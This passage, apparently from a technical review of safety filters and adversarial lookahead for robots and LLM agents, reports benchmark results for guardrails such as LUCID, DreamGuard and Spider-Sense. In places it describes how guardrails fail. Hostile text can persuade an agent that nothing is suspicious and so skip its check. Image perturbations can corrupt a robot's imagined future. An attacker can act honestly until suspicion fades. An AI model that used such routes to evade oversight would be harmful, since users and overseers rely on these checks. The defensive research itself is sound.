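Seo and Bajcsy prove that the safety value never overestimates how safe the robot is if the true dynamics lie within the limits and the value is exact. The trained networks only approximate this value, and a penalty discourages the adversary from exceeding the limits but doesn't prevent it.

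### What happens when the limits are wrong

The toy car is simple enough to solve exactly on a grid. Seo and Bajcsy tested two disturbances, one that pushes the car's position off course at up to 0.3 m/s in each direction and one that reverses the steering. In the table, a false alarm is a safe state that the filter marks as unsafe, and a missed danger is an unsafe state that it marks as safe.

| Limits on the adversary | False alarms, position | Missed dangers, position | False alarms, steering | Missed dangers, steering |
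|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 2.3% | 6.6% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Half the calibrated radius | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1.1% | 13.6% |
| Double the calibrated radius | 73.3% | 0.7% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| No outlier limit | 75.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary distance instead of divergence | 0.1% | 25.0% | 79.0% | 0% |
| No adversary | 0% | 33.7% | 0.6% | 13.0% |
| Worst of 10 random predictions | 16.2% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 2.6% |

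Doubling the radius lets the adversary move the centre of a bell curve only 41% further, yet false alarms under position disturbances rose from 2.3% to 73.3%. They rose much less under the steering disturbance. A designer who chose a radius by intuition could not know which case applied.

Under position disturbances, removing the outlier limit did about as much damage as doubling the radius, even with the calibrated ball still in place. Under the steering disturbance, removing the limit caused three times as many false alarms as doubling the radius. Ordinary distance failed in opposite directions on the two problems, so no single correction would fix it.

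Taking the worst of ten random predictions is much simpler than training an adversary, and it missed fewer dangers than LUCID, but it was prone to false alarms. When the filters had to keep the car safe under position disturbances, this method failed in 3.4% of runs, LUCID in 2.1%, and the filter with no adversary in 21.8%.

Seo and Bajcsy also reversed the game, so that the disturbance network was trained to help the car. A correct filter should then behave as if there were no disturbance. Without the outlier limit, the network produced escapes that were not real, and the filter marked 31.8% of truly unsafe states as safe. With LUCID's limits, the figure was 5.9%.

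### Sliding blocks and fried eggs

A harder test used a simulated robot arm that tilts one block so that a second block slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied from run to run, and the robot could not observe them. Seo and Bajcsy filtered two task policies, one that had learned from rewards and one that imitated successful demonstrations.

| Filter | Success, reward policy | Failure, reward policy | Success, imitation policy | Failure, imitation policy |
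|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| No adversary | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| Adversary without the outlier limit | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

The remaining runs ended without a success or a failure. When the filter had no outlier limit, the robot never finished the task, and it still failed in 43% of runs with the reward policy. Making the filter more pessimistic did not reliably make the robot safer, probably because a filter that predicts disaster after every action cannot identify the least dangerous one.

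LUCID still raised the reward policy's success from 43% to 81% when Seo and Bajcsy fixed the mass and friction, so the gain did not depend only on hidden physics. The filter with no adversary reached 60%. The remaining uncertainty came from the model itself, which cannot determine a block's exact angle from an image.

Another test replayed the commands from 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 settings of the physics. LUCID reduced failures from 47% to 11%, and 77 of the 100 demonstrations stayed free of failure in all 20 settings, compared with 10 without a filter. But the success rate hardly changed, at 34% with LUCID and 33% without a filter. More than half of the runs with LUCID neither failed nor finished the task. One likely reason is that fixed commands cannot adapt after the filter has moved the arm.

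A real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping it or turning it over. The spatula's surface was either bare metal or one of two kinds of tape. In the filtering tests, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%. When the robot instead chose among eight candidate motions, each lasting 16 actions, its success rate rose from 35% to 70%. With 20 trials for each method, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the methods were equally good.

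In the block and egg tests, the changes in physics were not chosen to defeat the filter. Nguyen and colleagues' walking robot also did well against random disturbances, but it survived only 3% of games against an adversary trained to beat its filter. Nobody has reported a comparable test for LUCID with blocks or eggs.

### What the calibration can promise

For the egg task, Seo and Bajcsy calibrated the limits on 50 trajectories. A 1% miss rate would require the 51st-smallest of 50 values, which does not exist. The lowest rate that 50 trajectories can support is 1/51, or about 2%. A 1% rate needs at least 99 trajectories, and a 0.1% rate needs at least 999. Because ε and c can each miss, the chance that at least one misses may be twice as high.

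The 2% is also an average over all possible sets of 50 trajectories. Seo and Bajcsy give a formula for how much the rate varies between sets. It implies that about one set in 20 would give a true miss rate above 5.8%, even with ε at the largest value in the set.

All of this assumes that the robot works in the same conditions as those in the calibration data. A new spatula coating or an attacker would break that assumption. The filter may break it too, because its interventions can take the robot into states that are rare in the data. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so with a 2% miss rate, most of the misses could occur in the few situations where the egg is about to fall.

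### Dangers the model does not contain

Suppose the egg slides at different speeds in the egg recordings but never sticks to the spatula. A larger ε lets the adversary simulate faster and slower slides, but the world model still has not learned what a stuck egg looks like. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that LUCID cannot recover outcomes the model has not learned to represent. The outlier limit prevents false alarms, but it can also cause missed ones. Even if some latent state happened to represent a stuck egg, the limit would probably exclude it because no recording contains one.

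This restriction also applied to LUCID's predecessor, which had no adversary. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, taught a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They state that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier.

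Hand-written simulators have the same gap. Suppose the email agent's colleague Dana has a mailbox rule that forwards every message to an outside contractor, but the agent's simulator has no forwarding rules. No document the attacker model writes will make a simulated file reach the contractor, no matter how many attacks are run.

The direct remedy is to add the missing mechanism to the world model, which usually means first learning of it from an incident or a deliberate test. For robots, Seo and Bajcsy call for recordings that include failures, rare outcomes and varied physical conditions.

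A designer can also make the agent avoid actions it knows little about. In the block task, Seo and Bajcsy trained five versions of a prediction network and lowered the robot's safety score wherever the five disagreed. This penalty discouraged the robot from taking unfamiliar actions, while the outlier limit stopped the adversary from using unfamiliar states.

Other protections work without a correct prediction. If the email agent has no access to the payroll folder, Dana's forwarding rule cannot leak the payroll file, whether or not the simulator includes that rule.

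### Simulations that start from a false picture

Suppose the simulator is perfect, but the agent believes that Dana still works on the budget when she changed jobs yesterday. In every rollout, the file reaches someone who is allowed to see it. More rollouts or a stronger adversary would not reveal the mistake, because the adversary cannot change facts that the simulation takes as given.

The CARRL method dealt with one version of this problem by planning for every true state close to what the sensors reported. That works for a distance that may be off by a metre, but not for a fact that is simply out of date. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, propose that the agent look up such facts before it acts. Their method, EnvProbe, scores each stored belief by adding four numbers between 0 and 1:

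priority = importance to the task + relevance to the next action + age + uncertainty

Age reaches its maximum after ten steps without a check. If the highest total passes a threshold and the agent has checks left in its budget, it looks up that fact, corrects its belief and plans again. In an illustrative case, the email agent's belief about Dana's access might score 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.9, and its belief about the owner's time zone 0.2 + 0 + 1 + 0.3 = 1.5. With a threshold of 2, the agent would look up Dana's access but not the time zone.

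The belief about Dana had a low uncertainty score, so a rule that checked only doubtful beliefs would have skipped it. The other three numbers matter because an agent can be confident and wrong.

In three small simulated environments, Song and Cai found that an agent with EnvProbe ended with a much more accurate picture of its surroundings than one that never checked. But every check uses up a step, so a more accurate picture doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its task. The environments also always returned the true value. An agent that faces an attacker has to check the fact in a source the attacker cannot edit, such as the company's access list, instead of relying on the document or its sender.

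*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) shows that small changes to a camera image can corrupt the future a robot imagines. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) shows that such changes can also break the link between that future and the robot's action. A detector for unnatural futures can catch the first kind of attack but would not be enough for the second, so a filter also has to check that the command about to run is the one it simulated.

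### How small errors compound

A rollout feeds each prediction into the next one. If every step has an independent 2% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 0.33

| Chance of error per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

Real errors are not independent. They may cluster in a few hard situations, in which case most rollouts are more accurate than the table indicates. But one wrong step can also put the simulation in a state where the next prediction is harder, and an adversary steers towards the steps where the model errs.

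*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) measured how often language models write legal moves when they simulate Chinese chess. Its test, XiangqiBench, lets a model try a line of up to eight moves, counting both sides, on a copy of the board, but the model has to write all the moves in advance. When a model tried one move, it was legal 96.3% of the time. If errors were independent at that rate, 86% of four-move lines would be fully legal, but only 47.6% of lines with three or four moves were, and 37.4% of those with five to eight. Part of the drop arises because GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models, mostly tried single moves.

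Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured the same effect in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and carry them out simultaneously. They trained language models on recorded games to predict the next board. Their larger trained model, Qwen3-8B, predicted the whole fifth board correctly 68.8% of the time when given every player's orders and the true board before each step, but only 13.2% of the time when it had to build on its own predictions. If errors were independent, a model with a 68.8% success rate per step would get all five steps right 15% of the time. GPT-6-Sol, without this training, fell from 57.2% to 0.2%, far below the 6% that independent errors would give.

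The usual remedy is to keep rollouts short and start each one from a fresh observation. Nakamura and colleagues ended imagined rollouts after 25 steps to limit drift, and designers of guardrails for language-model agents face a similar choice. But if the rollouts are too short, a reach-avoid filter rejects safe actions.

### Opponents the agent imagines wrongly

A simulation can follow every rule and still mislead an agent if the opponent acts differently than simulated. In XiangqiBench, models played against a strong chess engine from 119 endgames that they could win by force. Chai and colleagues found 1,677 cases in which a model simulated a legal line and then played the line's first move in the game. In 49.3% of these cases, the engine's reply differed from the one the model had assumed.

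Many of the assumed replies may have been just as good, because a position can have several equally strong defences. Other mistakes were decisive. In the 81 positions where the engine was threatening to win on its next move, models that could see the board throughout lost 23.8% of games immediately because their first move did not stop the threat.

Simulation still helped the strongest models. Chai and colleagues reran GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without the simulator, giving each model the positions it had won at least once. Without the simulator, GPT-5.5's win rate fell from 39.7% to 25.4% and Gemini's fell from 48.3% to 33.3%. Each model played only about 20 positions, and only GPT-5.5's drop was statistically significant. Newer models have since replaced both. A weaker model, DeepSeek V3.2, spent about as large a share of its actions on simulation as Gemini did but won only 0.3%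 of its games.

Simulating an opponent inaccurately can be better than not simulating one at all, at least for checking whether the agent's own moves work. An agent doing worst-case lookahead should consider more than the reply it expects. In chess, it can get the opponent's reply from an engine or search all the legal replies.

An agent playing Diplomacy faces six opponents and has no engine that predicts their intentions. After training on 16 times as much data, Ni and colleagues' Qwen3-8B predicted 93.8% of next boards correctly when given every player's orders, but only 24.4% when given just the agent's own. With the extra data, the model learned the rules of the game but not how to predict the other players' orders.

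Ni and colleagues then tested how this affects planning. An agent played ten phases inside each model, and the researchers replayed its orders in the real game, where the opponents could respond. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres, the territories players compete for, as it started with. When it played directly in the real game, it succeeded 65% of the time.

| World model | Own orders known: inside the model | Own orders known: replayed | All orders known: inside the model | All orders known: replayed |
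|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |

When the models had to guess the other players' orders, plans reached 65% inside the model but only about 41% when replayed. This drop exaggerates the effect of bad guesses, because replayed orders are fixed, while an agent in the real game can change its plan. With the trained models, replayed plans reached only about 51% even when the model had known everyone's orders. So about 9 points of the loss come from not knowing the other players' orders, and roughly 14 have other causes.

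The agent also gained almost nothing by using a model to choose among several sets of orders when the opponents' orders were unknown. As Ni and colleagues gave it more sets to choose from, the predicted gain of its choice grew, but the real gain did not. The agent was picking the set whose value the model overestimated most, which is model exploitation by the agent itself.

One cause of error is that the model can predict different opponents' orders for each candidate. When changing the agent's orders made no difference to the real board, the trained models still predicted a difference more than half the time. Giving them the other players' orders cut this to about 30%. An agent could reduce the error by drawing up one list of possible orders for its opponents and testing every candidate against it. It could then compare each candidate's worst result, although six rivals who also compete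 with one another will seldom coordinate on the orders that hurt the agent most.

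## Reducing computing cost and over-caution

Testing every candidate action against every response an opponent might make multiplies the computation and gives the agent more chances to find a reason to reject a safe action. A designer therefore has to set limits on both computing and unnecessary interventions.

### What one check costs

For an agent that simulates its adversary with language models, the number of model calls per decision is

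calls = C × N × H × m

Here C is the number of candidate actions, N the number of adversary samples for each, H the horizon in steps and m the number of model calls per step.

Suppose the email agent considers 3 plans and tries 10 hostile documents against each, looking 4 steps ahead. Each step takes 3 model calls: one to simulate the tools and any hostile text they return, one to simulate the agent, and one to judge the result. That makes 360 calls. Assume that each call reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200, at prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Each call then costs $0.006, and the whole check costs $2.16. Running the check before every tool call in a task with 20 tool calls would cost $43.20.

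At two seconds a call, one check takes 12 minutes if the calls run in sequence. Running the 30 rollouts in parallel cuts this to 24 seconds but doesn't change the cost. Catching a 5% weakness 99% of the time takes 90 hostile documents, which raises the cost of a check to $19.44. The formula assumes that each sample is a single line of play. If the attacker model wrote 10 alternatives at each of the 4 steps, every plan would have 10,000 lines of play.

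### Simulating fewer actions

The simplest way to reduce computation is to simulate an adversary only before actions that the agent cannot undo, such as sending a file, and let the agent search and read freely. Another is to give every action a quick, lightweight check and run the simulation only for suspicious ones. The shares in this table are illustrative.

| What the guardrail simulates | Model calls per task | Cost per task |
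|---|---|---|
| All 20 tool calls | 7,200 | $43.20 |
| The 2 irreversible calls | 720 | $4.32 |
| The riskiest 2 calls, after one screening call for each of the 20 | 740 | $4.44 |
| One of the 2 irreversible calls, after screening both | 362 | $2.17 |

Whether an action is reversible depends on what came before it. Moving an internal file into a shared workspace is easy to undo until someone creates a public link to that workspace. A guardrail that runs only when the link is created must therefore examine the workspace's current contents. Skipping the check before the agent opens a shared document also means losing the chance to restrict the agent's permissions before it reads any hostile text.

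Screening loses some protection because the agent never runs the full simulation on actions the screen clears. If the screen flags 90% of dangerous actions and the simulation catches 95% of those, the two together catch 85.5%. The screen should therefore err towards sending too many actions to the simulation.

*Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent itself as the first screen, instructing it to flag anything suspicious in the user's request, its own plan, its next action or a tool's output. A program then compares the flagged text with stored attack patterns and returns a verdict at once if it finds a close match. Otherwise, a language model examines the text alongside the most similar stored cases.

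On the team's own benchmark, this added 8% to the running time of a Qwen-max agent and 37% to that of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent. Two guardrails that check at fixed stages added 197% to 381%. Attacks succeeded 13.6% of the time with Qwen-max and 9.5% with Claude, compared with 31–33% for the other guardrails. The obvious weakness is that hostile text can prevent the check by convincing the agent that nothing is wrong. Removing the flag for the agent's actions raised the attack success rate by 29.9 percentage points.

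A designer can also do the expensive work before release, as with the walking robot's trained adversary. If training a small guardrail costs $10,000 and saves $2 per check, it pays for itself after 5,000 checks. But the training covers only the tools and attacks in its data, so adding a new tool may require paying to train the guardrail again.

### Predicting risk without writing text

Language-model rollouts are slow partly because a model has to write out every imagined screen and file. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, avoid this by predicting a compact latent state. Before each tool call, their guardrail does the following:

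1. A language model with 4 billion parameters converts the task, the latest tool output and the proposed call into lists of numbers. It writes no text.
2. A small recurrent network combines these numbers with a running summary of the task and predicts the next latent state. The summary has a fixed size, so later checks take no longer than early ones.
3. From the predicted state, one score estimates whether this call would cause harm immediately. Another estimates whether the run is heading towards harm.
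4. The guardrail averages the second score over recent steps in two ways and combines both averages with the first score.

The combined score S follows a "noisy-or" rule, which leaves S low only if every warning is weak. With equal weights, warnings of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 give

S = 1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.66

The guardrail blocks the call if the immediate score reaches one threshold, holds it if S reaches another, and otherwise lets it pass. To train the score for approaching harm, Lin and colleagues set the target to 1 for the harmful step and the step before it, 0.51 for two steps before the harmful step, and 0.26 for three steps before.

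They set the thresholds on safe runs only, using the same kind of conformal calibration as LUCID. To set the hold threshold, they choose the share α of safe runs that may have a false alarm, then calibrate on the highest S in each run. This limits unnecessary interventions, whereas LUCID's calibration limited missed dangers, so the method does not guarantee a limit on how many attacks get through.

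Lin and colleagues then guarded a GPT-5.1 agent on 48 unsafe and 52 benign cases. The delays below are averages from separate tests on four benchmarks.

| Guardrail | Unsafe cases kept safe | Benign cases completed | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 48 | 49 of 52 | – |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 | 10.6 s |
| GuardAgent | 24 | 40 | 6.3 s |
| PolicyGuard | 24 | 42 | 0.09 s |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 | 0.08 s |
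| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 | – |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 | 0.025 s |

DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.92% and a utility rate of 90.38%. It beat TS-Guard by only three cases, but it was far faster than the guardrails that reason in text. SafePred had a low completion rate, although in its developers' own tests its advice helped agents finish more tasks. SafePred would have lost that advantage if the shared test set-up only allowed or blocked calls.

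The limit on false alarms did not carry over to new tasks. DreamGuard was trained and calibrated on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, where it stopped 3.7% of safe runs. With the same thresholds, it stopped 29.4% on AgentDojo and 13.6% and 9.8% on two other benchmarks. For the test with GPT-5.1, α was set to 0.6, a nominal false-alarm limit of 60% of safe runs, yet the agent completed only two fewer benign cases than without a guardrail. A designer would need to recalibrate the thresholds on safe runs from the agent's actual work.

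Remembering the task reduces over-caution. When Lin and colleagues removed the recurrent summary, the false alarm rate on one benchmark rose from 9.8% to 73.7%.

DreamGuard predicts consequences and does not simulate an attacker. But at 25 ms a step, the 120 simulated steps in the email example would take 3 seconds in sequence instead of 12 minutes. Simulating attacks in a latent state might therefore be fast enough to be practical, if the attacker had limits like LUCID's to rule out impossible futures.

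### How much imagining the future adds

A guardrail could also judge an action from the present situation alone, without predicting what follows. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured what a guardrail would lose by doing this. Their robot arm plans about a second of motion at a time, as a chunk of 16 commands. A video model predicts how the scene will look afterwards, and a small network called Safe-Guard scores the risk. If the score is too high, the arm retreats and plans again.

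The researchers retrained Safe-Guard with different sources for the imagined future and tested each version on 300 questions, 100 of them about hazardous motions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hazards detected and the share of safe motions accepted. The last column shows results for motions that the robot's own policy proposed.

| Source of the future | Added delay | Accuracy, 300 questions | Accuracy, robot's proposals |
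|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 92.0% | 80.2% |
| Drawing of the gripper's path | Under 1 ms | 92.9% | 81.4% |
| Separately trained world model | 31 ms | 94.2% | 83.0% |
| Robot's own video model | 29 ms | 95.7% | 85.3% |
| Same model, five times as many refinement steps | 121 ms | 95.6% | 85.3% |
| Much larger video model | 640 ms | 96.8% | 87.2% |
| True simulator | – | 97.9% | 89.9% |

On the 300 questions, the 29 ms forecast adds 3.7 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a perfect forecast. A 640 ms forecast adds another 1.1 points, and refining the small model's images adds nothing. The forecast helps most with objects that slip or fall, since the commanded path already reveals most collisions.

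In 400 trials on a simulated robot, hazards occurred in 27.0% with no guard, 16.8% with Safe-Guard but no imagined frames, and 10.8% with the full system. So more than half of the improvement came from judging the present scene and the commands. The robot also completed slightly more tasks with the guard than without it. On a real arm with staged hazards, the full system reduced hazardous runs from 43 of 60 to 6, and the version without imagined frames reduced them to 13.

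Shan and colleagues simulate one future for each motion, without an adversary. Running ten adversarial variations in sequence, at 29 ms each, would take about 0.3 seconds, which is still less than the one second of motion being checked. But their system cannot flag a problem that its video model doesn't predict, and the same model helps to propose the motion.

### The price of a false alarm

Most of Safe-Guard's interventions were unnecessary. In 160 trials, it rejected 208 chunks. Shan and colleagues replayed each one from a saved state and found that 161 would have caused no harm. Each false alarm added an average of 1.4 seconds.

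This happens even with a fairly accurate guard, because dangerous actions are rare. In the larger 400-trial test, an earlier version of Safe-Guard rejected 82% of hazardous chunks and 5.3% of safe ones. But only 178 of the 9,936 proposed chunks were hazardous, so it rejected 146 chunks correctly and 520 wrongly. If the email agent's guardrail had the same rates and asked the owner about every rejection, nearly four in five questions would be about harmless actions.

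Lowering the risk threshold prevents more hazards but causes more retreats. Results for the 160 trials were:

| Risk threshold | Chunks rejected | Trials with a hazard | Retreat time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.1% | 20 | 1.0 s |
| 0.40 | 5.4% | 13 | 1.8 s |
| 0.30 | 9.8% | 9 | 3.2 s |

Lowering the setting from 0.60 to 0.40 prevented seven hazards and added 128 seconds over all the trials, or about 18 seconds per hazard prevented. Lowering it further to 0.30 prevented four more and added about 56 seconds for each. The 0.40 setting is better if a hazard means a dropped block that someone can pick up in 30 seconds, but 0.30 is probably worth the extra time if it means a broken vial.

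### Boundaries that grow too fast

If a guard's calculations include impossible futures, changing its threshold cannot fix the problem. For example, one filter's rough outer boundary made it override a robot about five times as often as necessary. Simple boundaries can grow much faster than the set of states they enclose, so they can include states that cannot occur.

Suppose the possible states form a square on a graph of position against speed. A swinging load speeds up toward the middle of its swing and slows down toward the ends, which rotates the square. If the filter can store only upright boxes, then after a 45-degree turn it has to enclose the tilted square in a box with twice the area. The next step rotates that larger box and encloses it in another, which doubles the area again. After five steps, the box covers 32 times the area of the true set, and almost all of the states in it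 are unreachable.

A filter can use shapes that turn with the system, which takes more computing, or look fewer steps ahead from each fresh measurement. The match filter instead dropped the boundary and its guarantee.

### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. When a robot's surroundings get complex enough, as in a crowd, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. This can happen even when its predictions are good.

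Uncertainty seems like the obvious cause of over-caution. A robot in a 4 m corridor might face two people walking towards it, each half a metre wide. If each could drift sideways at up to 0.5 m/s in either direction, then two seconds later each might be anywhere in a strip 2.5 m wide. Together the strips can cover the whole corridor, so a worst-case planner finds no gap.

Trautman and Krause found that uncertainty has little to do with the problem, and a variation of the example shows why better prediction may not help. Four people walk abreast down the corridor, with gaps of 0.4 m between them and beside the walls. The robot is 0.6 m wide, so it can't fit through any of them, even if it knows everyone's path exactly. But the gaps total 2 m, and real people would shift a little to let the robot through.

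*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot that does not expect people to cooperate chooses a highly evasive path instead of adjusting its movement to theirs. The remedy is to predict the movements of the people and the robot jointly, so that each makes room for the others. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, develops such a model, called interacting Gaussian processes, and argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates cooperation.

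A designer who uses the cooperative model removes from the adversary's options the moves in which people ignore the robot. This is reasonable for most pedestrians but wrong for someone looking at a phone. A robot could use the cooperative model to choose its route and keep a worst-case filter for the last metre, where the filter only has to ensure that the robot can stop. The robot would still sometimes freeze. *Frozone* (2020), a method that steers a robot away from areas where it might freeze, reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it without people's cooperation. None of this helps the email agent against an attacker, who has no reason to cooperate.

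### Learning during the encounter

A robot that faces a stranger can start by simulating a powerful adversary and reduce that adversary's power as evidence arrives. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car approaching someone who is crossing the road on foot or on a Segway. In the paper's model, a pedestrian crosses at up to 2 m/s and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s, so in two seconds the pedestrian can travel at most 4 m and the rider at most 16 m.

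The car keeps a belief b(θ), the probability that the person is of type θ. In the simulation, the adversary may make a move only if the move fits some type whose probability is at least ε. Suppose the car starts at 50% each for pedestrian and Segway rider, and every observation is three times as likely from a pedestrian as from a Segway rider. The probability of a Segway rider falls to 25% after one observation and 10% after two. If ε is 20%, the adversary loses the Segway's fast moves after the second observation, but gets them back if the probability rises to at least 20% again.

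The car also plans for what it will learn later. Its simulated state z contains both the physical situation and the belief, so the reach-avoid calculation becomes

V(z) = min{ g(z), max( ℓ(z), max over u of [ min over d in D(b) of V(z′) ] ) }

where D(b) contains the moves that the current belief allows, and z′ includes the updated belief. The adversary can behave deceptively to keep its type unclear, and the car can act to reveal it. In one simulation, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements. The car turned left, which drew a response that exposed the person as a pedestrian, and then passed safely on the other side.

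Hu and colleagues compared this policy with three others in 1,000 simulated crossings for each condition. They counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure, and not finishing within 10 seconds as a timeout.

| Car's policy | Failures, assumption holds | Timeouts, assumption holds | Failures, assumption broken | Failures, ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the likeliest type | 40.7% | 0% | 62.5% | 10.3% |
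| Guards against currently likely types | 31.2% | 8.3% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Guards against every type | 22.3% | 62.3% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Plans for future learning | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.4% | 0.5% |

In the first and third columns, the person tries to cause a failure. Planning for future learning nearly eliminated timeouts and kept failures low, but only while the person's moves matched a type the car still considered plausible. When they didn't, the car failed more than four times as often as one that guarded against every type.

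The cautious policy's 22.3% failure rate comes from a trained approximation. In a simpler version that Hu and colleagues solved on a grid, neither the cautious policy nor the learning policy failed while the assumption held. The cautious car took 6.27 seconds on average, and the learning car took 4.73.

This approach therefore suits dealing with strangers whose movements reveal their type. It would be risky against an attacker who sends honest emails until the agent's suspicion falls below ε.

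A robot can also lose time because its ordinary planner doesn't account for the filter and repeatedly heads into situations that trigger it. Hu (2025), in *From Gambits to Assurances*, proposes having the planner predict when the filter will intervene and change course early to avoid last-minute manoeuvres. Hu also suggests using lights, sounds or vibrations to warn people working beside robots, so that they can move away before the robot has to stop.

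### Measuring over-caution

No single number captures how much a guard gets in the way.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of steps on which the guard replaces the agent's action | How much each override costs |
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe actions, or of safe runs, that the guard stops | How long the agent takes to recover |
| Time to goal | Average duration of completed tasks | Tasks the agent never completed |
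| Tasks abandoned | Share of tasks that end without success or failure | Delays in the tasks that it completed |

A low override rate can accompany slow work, as it did with the match filter on uneven ground.

False-alarm rates also need a stated unit. Safe-Guard's 5.3% is a rate per chunk, and a trial contains about 24 chunks. If the errors were independent, 73% of completely safe trials would have at least one false alarm. DreamGuard's rates are per run, so comparing them directly with Safe-Guard's would make DreamGuard look far more cautious than it is.

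Measuring false alarms requires finding out what the rejected actions would have done. Shan and colleagues could replay every rejected chunk in a simulator. The designer of an email agent could run a sample of held calls in a copy of the mailbox that cannot send anything.

Suppose that agent handles 50 tasks a day, with 20 tool calls each. If a guardrail simulated every call and wrongly stopped 5% of them, the owner would have to answer about 50 unnecessary questions a day. At 20 seconds each, answering them would take 17 minutes, and the simulations would cost $2,160. If the guardrail simulated only the two irreversible calls in each task, at the same false-alarm rate, the owner would answer 5 unnecessary questions and pay $216.

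## Testing whether the lookahead protects the agent

A guardrail can do well in a safety test that counts only attacks, even if it predicts nothing useful. Suppose it blocks each tool call at random with a 10% chance, and a blocked call ends the task. It would stop 65% of attacks that need ten calls, but it would also stop 88% of ordinary tasks that need 20.

### Comparisons to run

A designer can test whether the simulated adversary caused a good result by running the same tasks with several versions of the agent.

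| Version to compare with worst-case lookahead | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| No lookahead | The benefit of the whole component |
| Average-case lookahead: same rollouts, but the agent picks the best average | The benefit of planning for the worst |
| Random adversary: same number of rollouts, with responses drawn at random | The benefit of searching for harmful responses |
| Corrupted predictions: rollouts from a different task, or reversed verdicts | Whether the content of the simulation matters |

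The versions with lookahead should have the same computing budget, because otherwise a difference between them might only reflect extra rollouts. The designer then builds an attacker that knows how the full system works and tries to beat it. The designer should measure safety, task success and cost for each version on the same set of tasks.

A random adversary is a useful comparison but a poor final test, because it can miss weaknesses that a trained one finds, as it did with the walking robot's match filter. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared random and learned adversaries in simple poker games where the adversary takes away some of a player's legal actions. The learned adversary's advantage grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Tests with random adversaries may therefore become more misleading as the agent's situation becomes more complex.

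### Optional advice and compulsory checks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three ways of using a prediction:

1. No Prediction: the agent acts on its own reasoning.
2. Prediction-Informed: the agent may ask a world model about a proposed action, and may ignore the answer.
3. Prediction-Constrained: a gate checks proposed actions and blocks those it considers too risky. The agent then has to revise the action, and the gate checks the revision.

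The experiments used four language models in two environments. HarnessAudit has digital office tasks with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench has simulated household tasks. In the main tests, the same language model served as both agent and world model.

Each cell below gives the results for No Prediction, Prediction-Informed and Prediction-Constrained, in that order. The office scores are out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished work. The household figures are the percentages of runs that finished the task and passed the safety checks.

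| Model | Office: safety | Office: completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

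In the office tasks, the compulsory gate made all four models safer. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety score rose by 5.78 points, and its completion score fell by 4.66. In the household tasks, the gate helped only Gemini, and the failure rate of GPT-5.6-Terra's attempted actions rose from 6.1% to 12.7%.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen with two other models as predictors and ran a separate No Prediction baseline for each test. The baselines use no predictor, so all three scores should have been about equal, but they ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points in the office tasks is not much larger than that 2-point range. Qwen's loss from optional advice seems less likely to be noise, because its safety score fell by 3.4 to 5.9 points with all three predictors.

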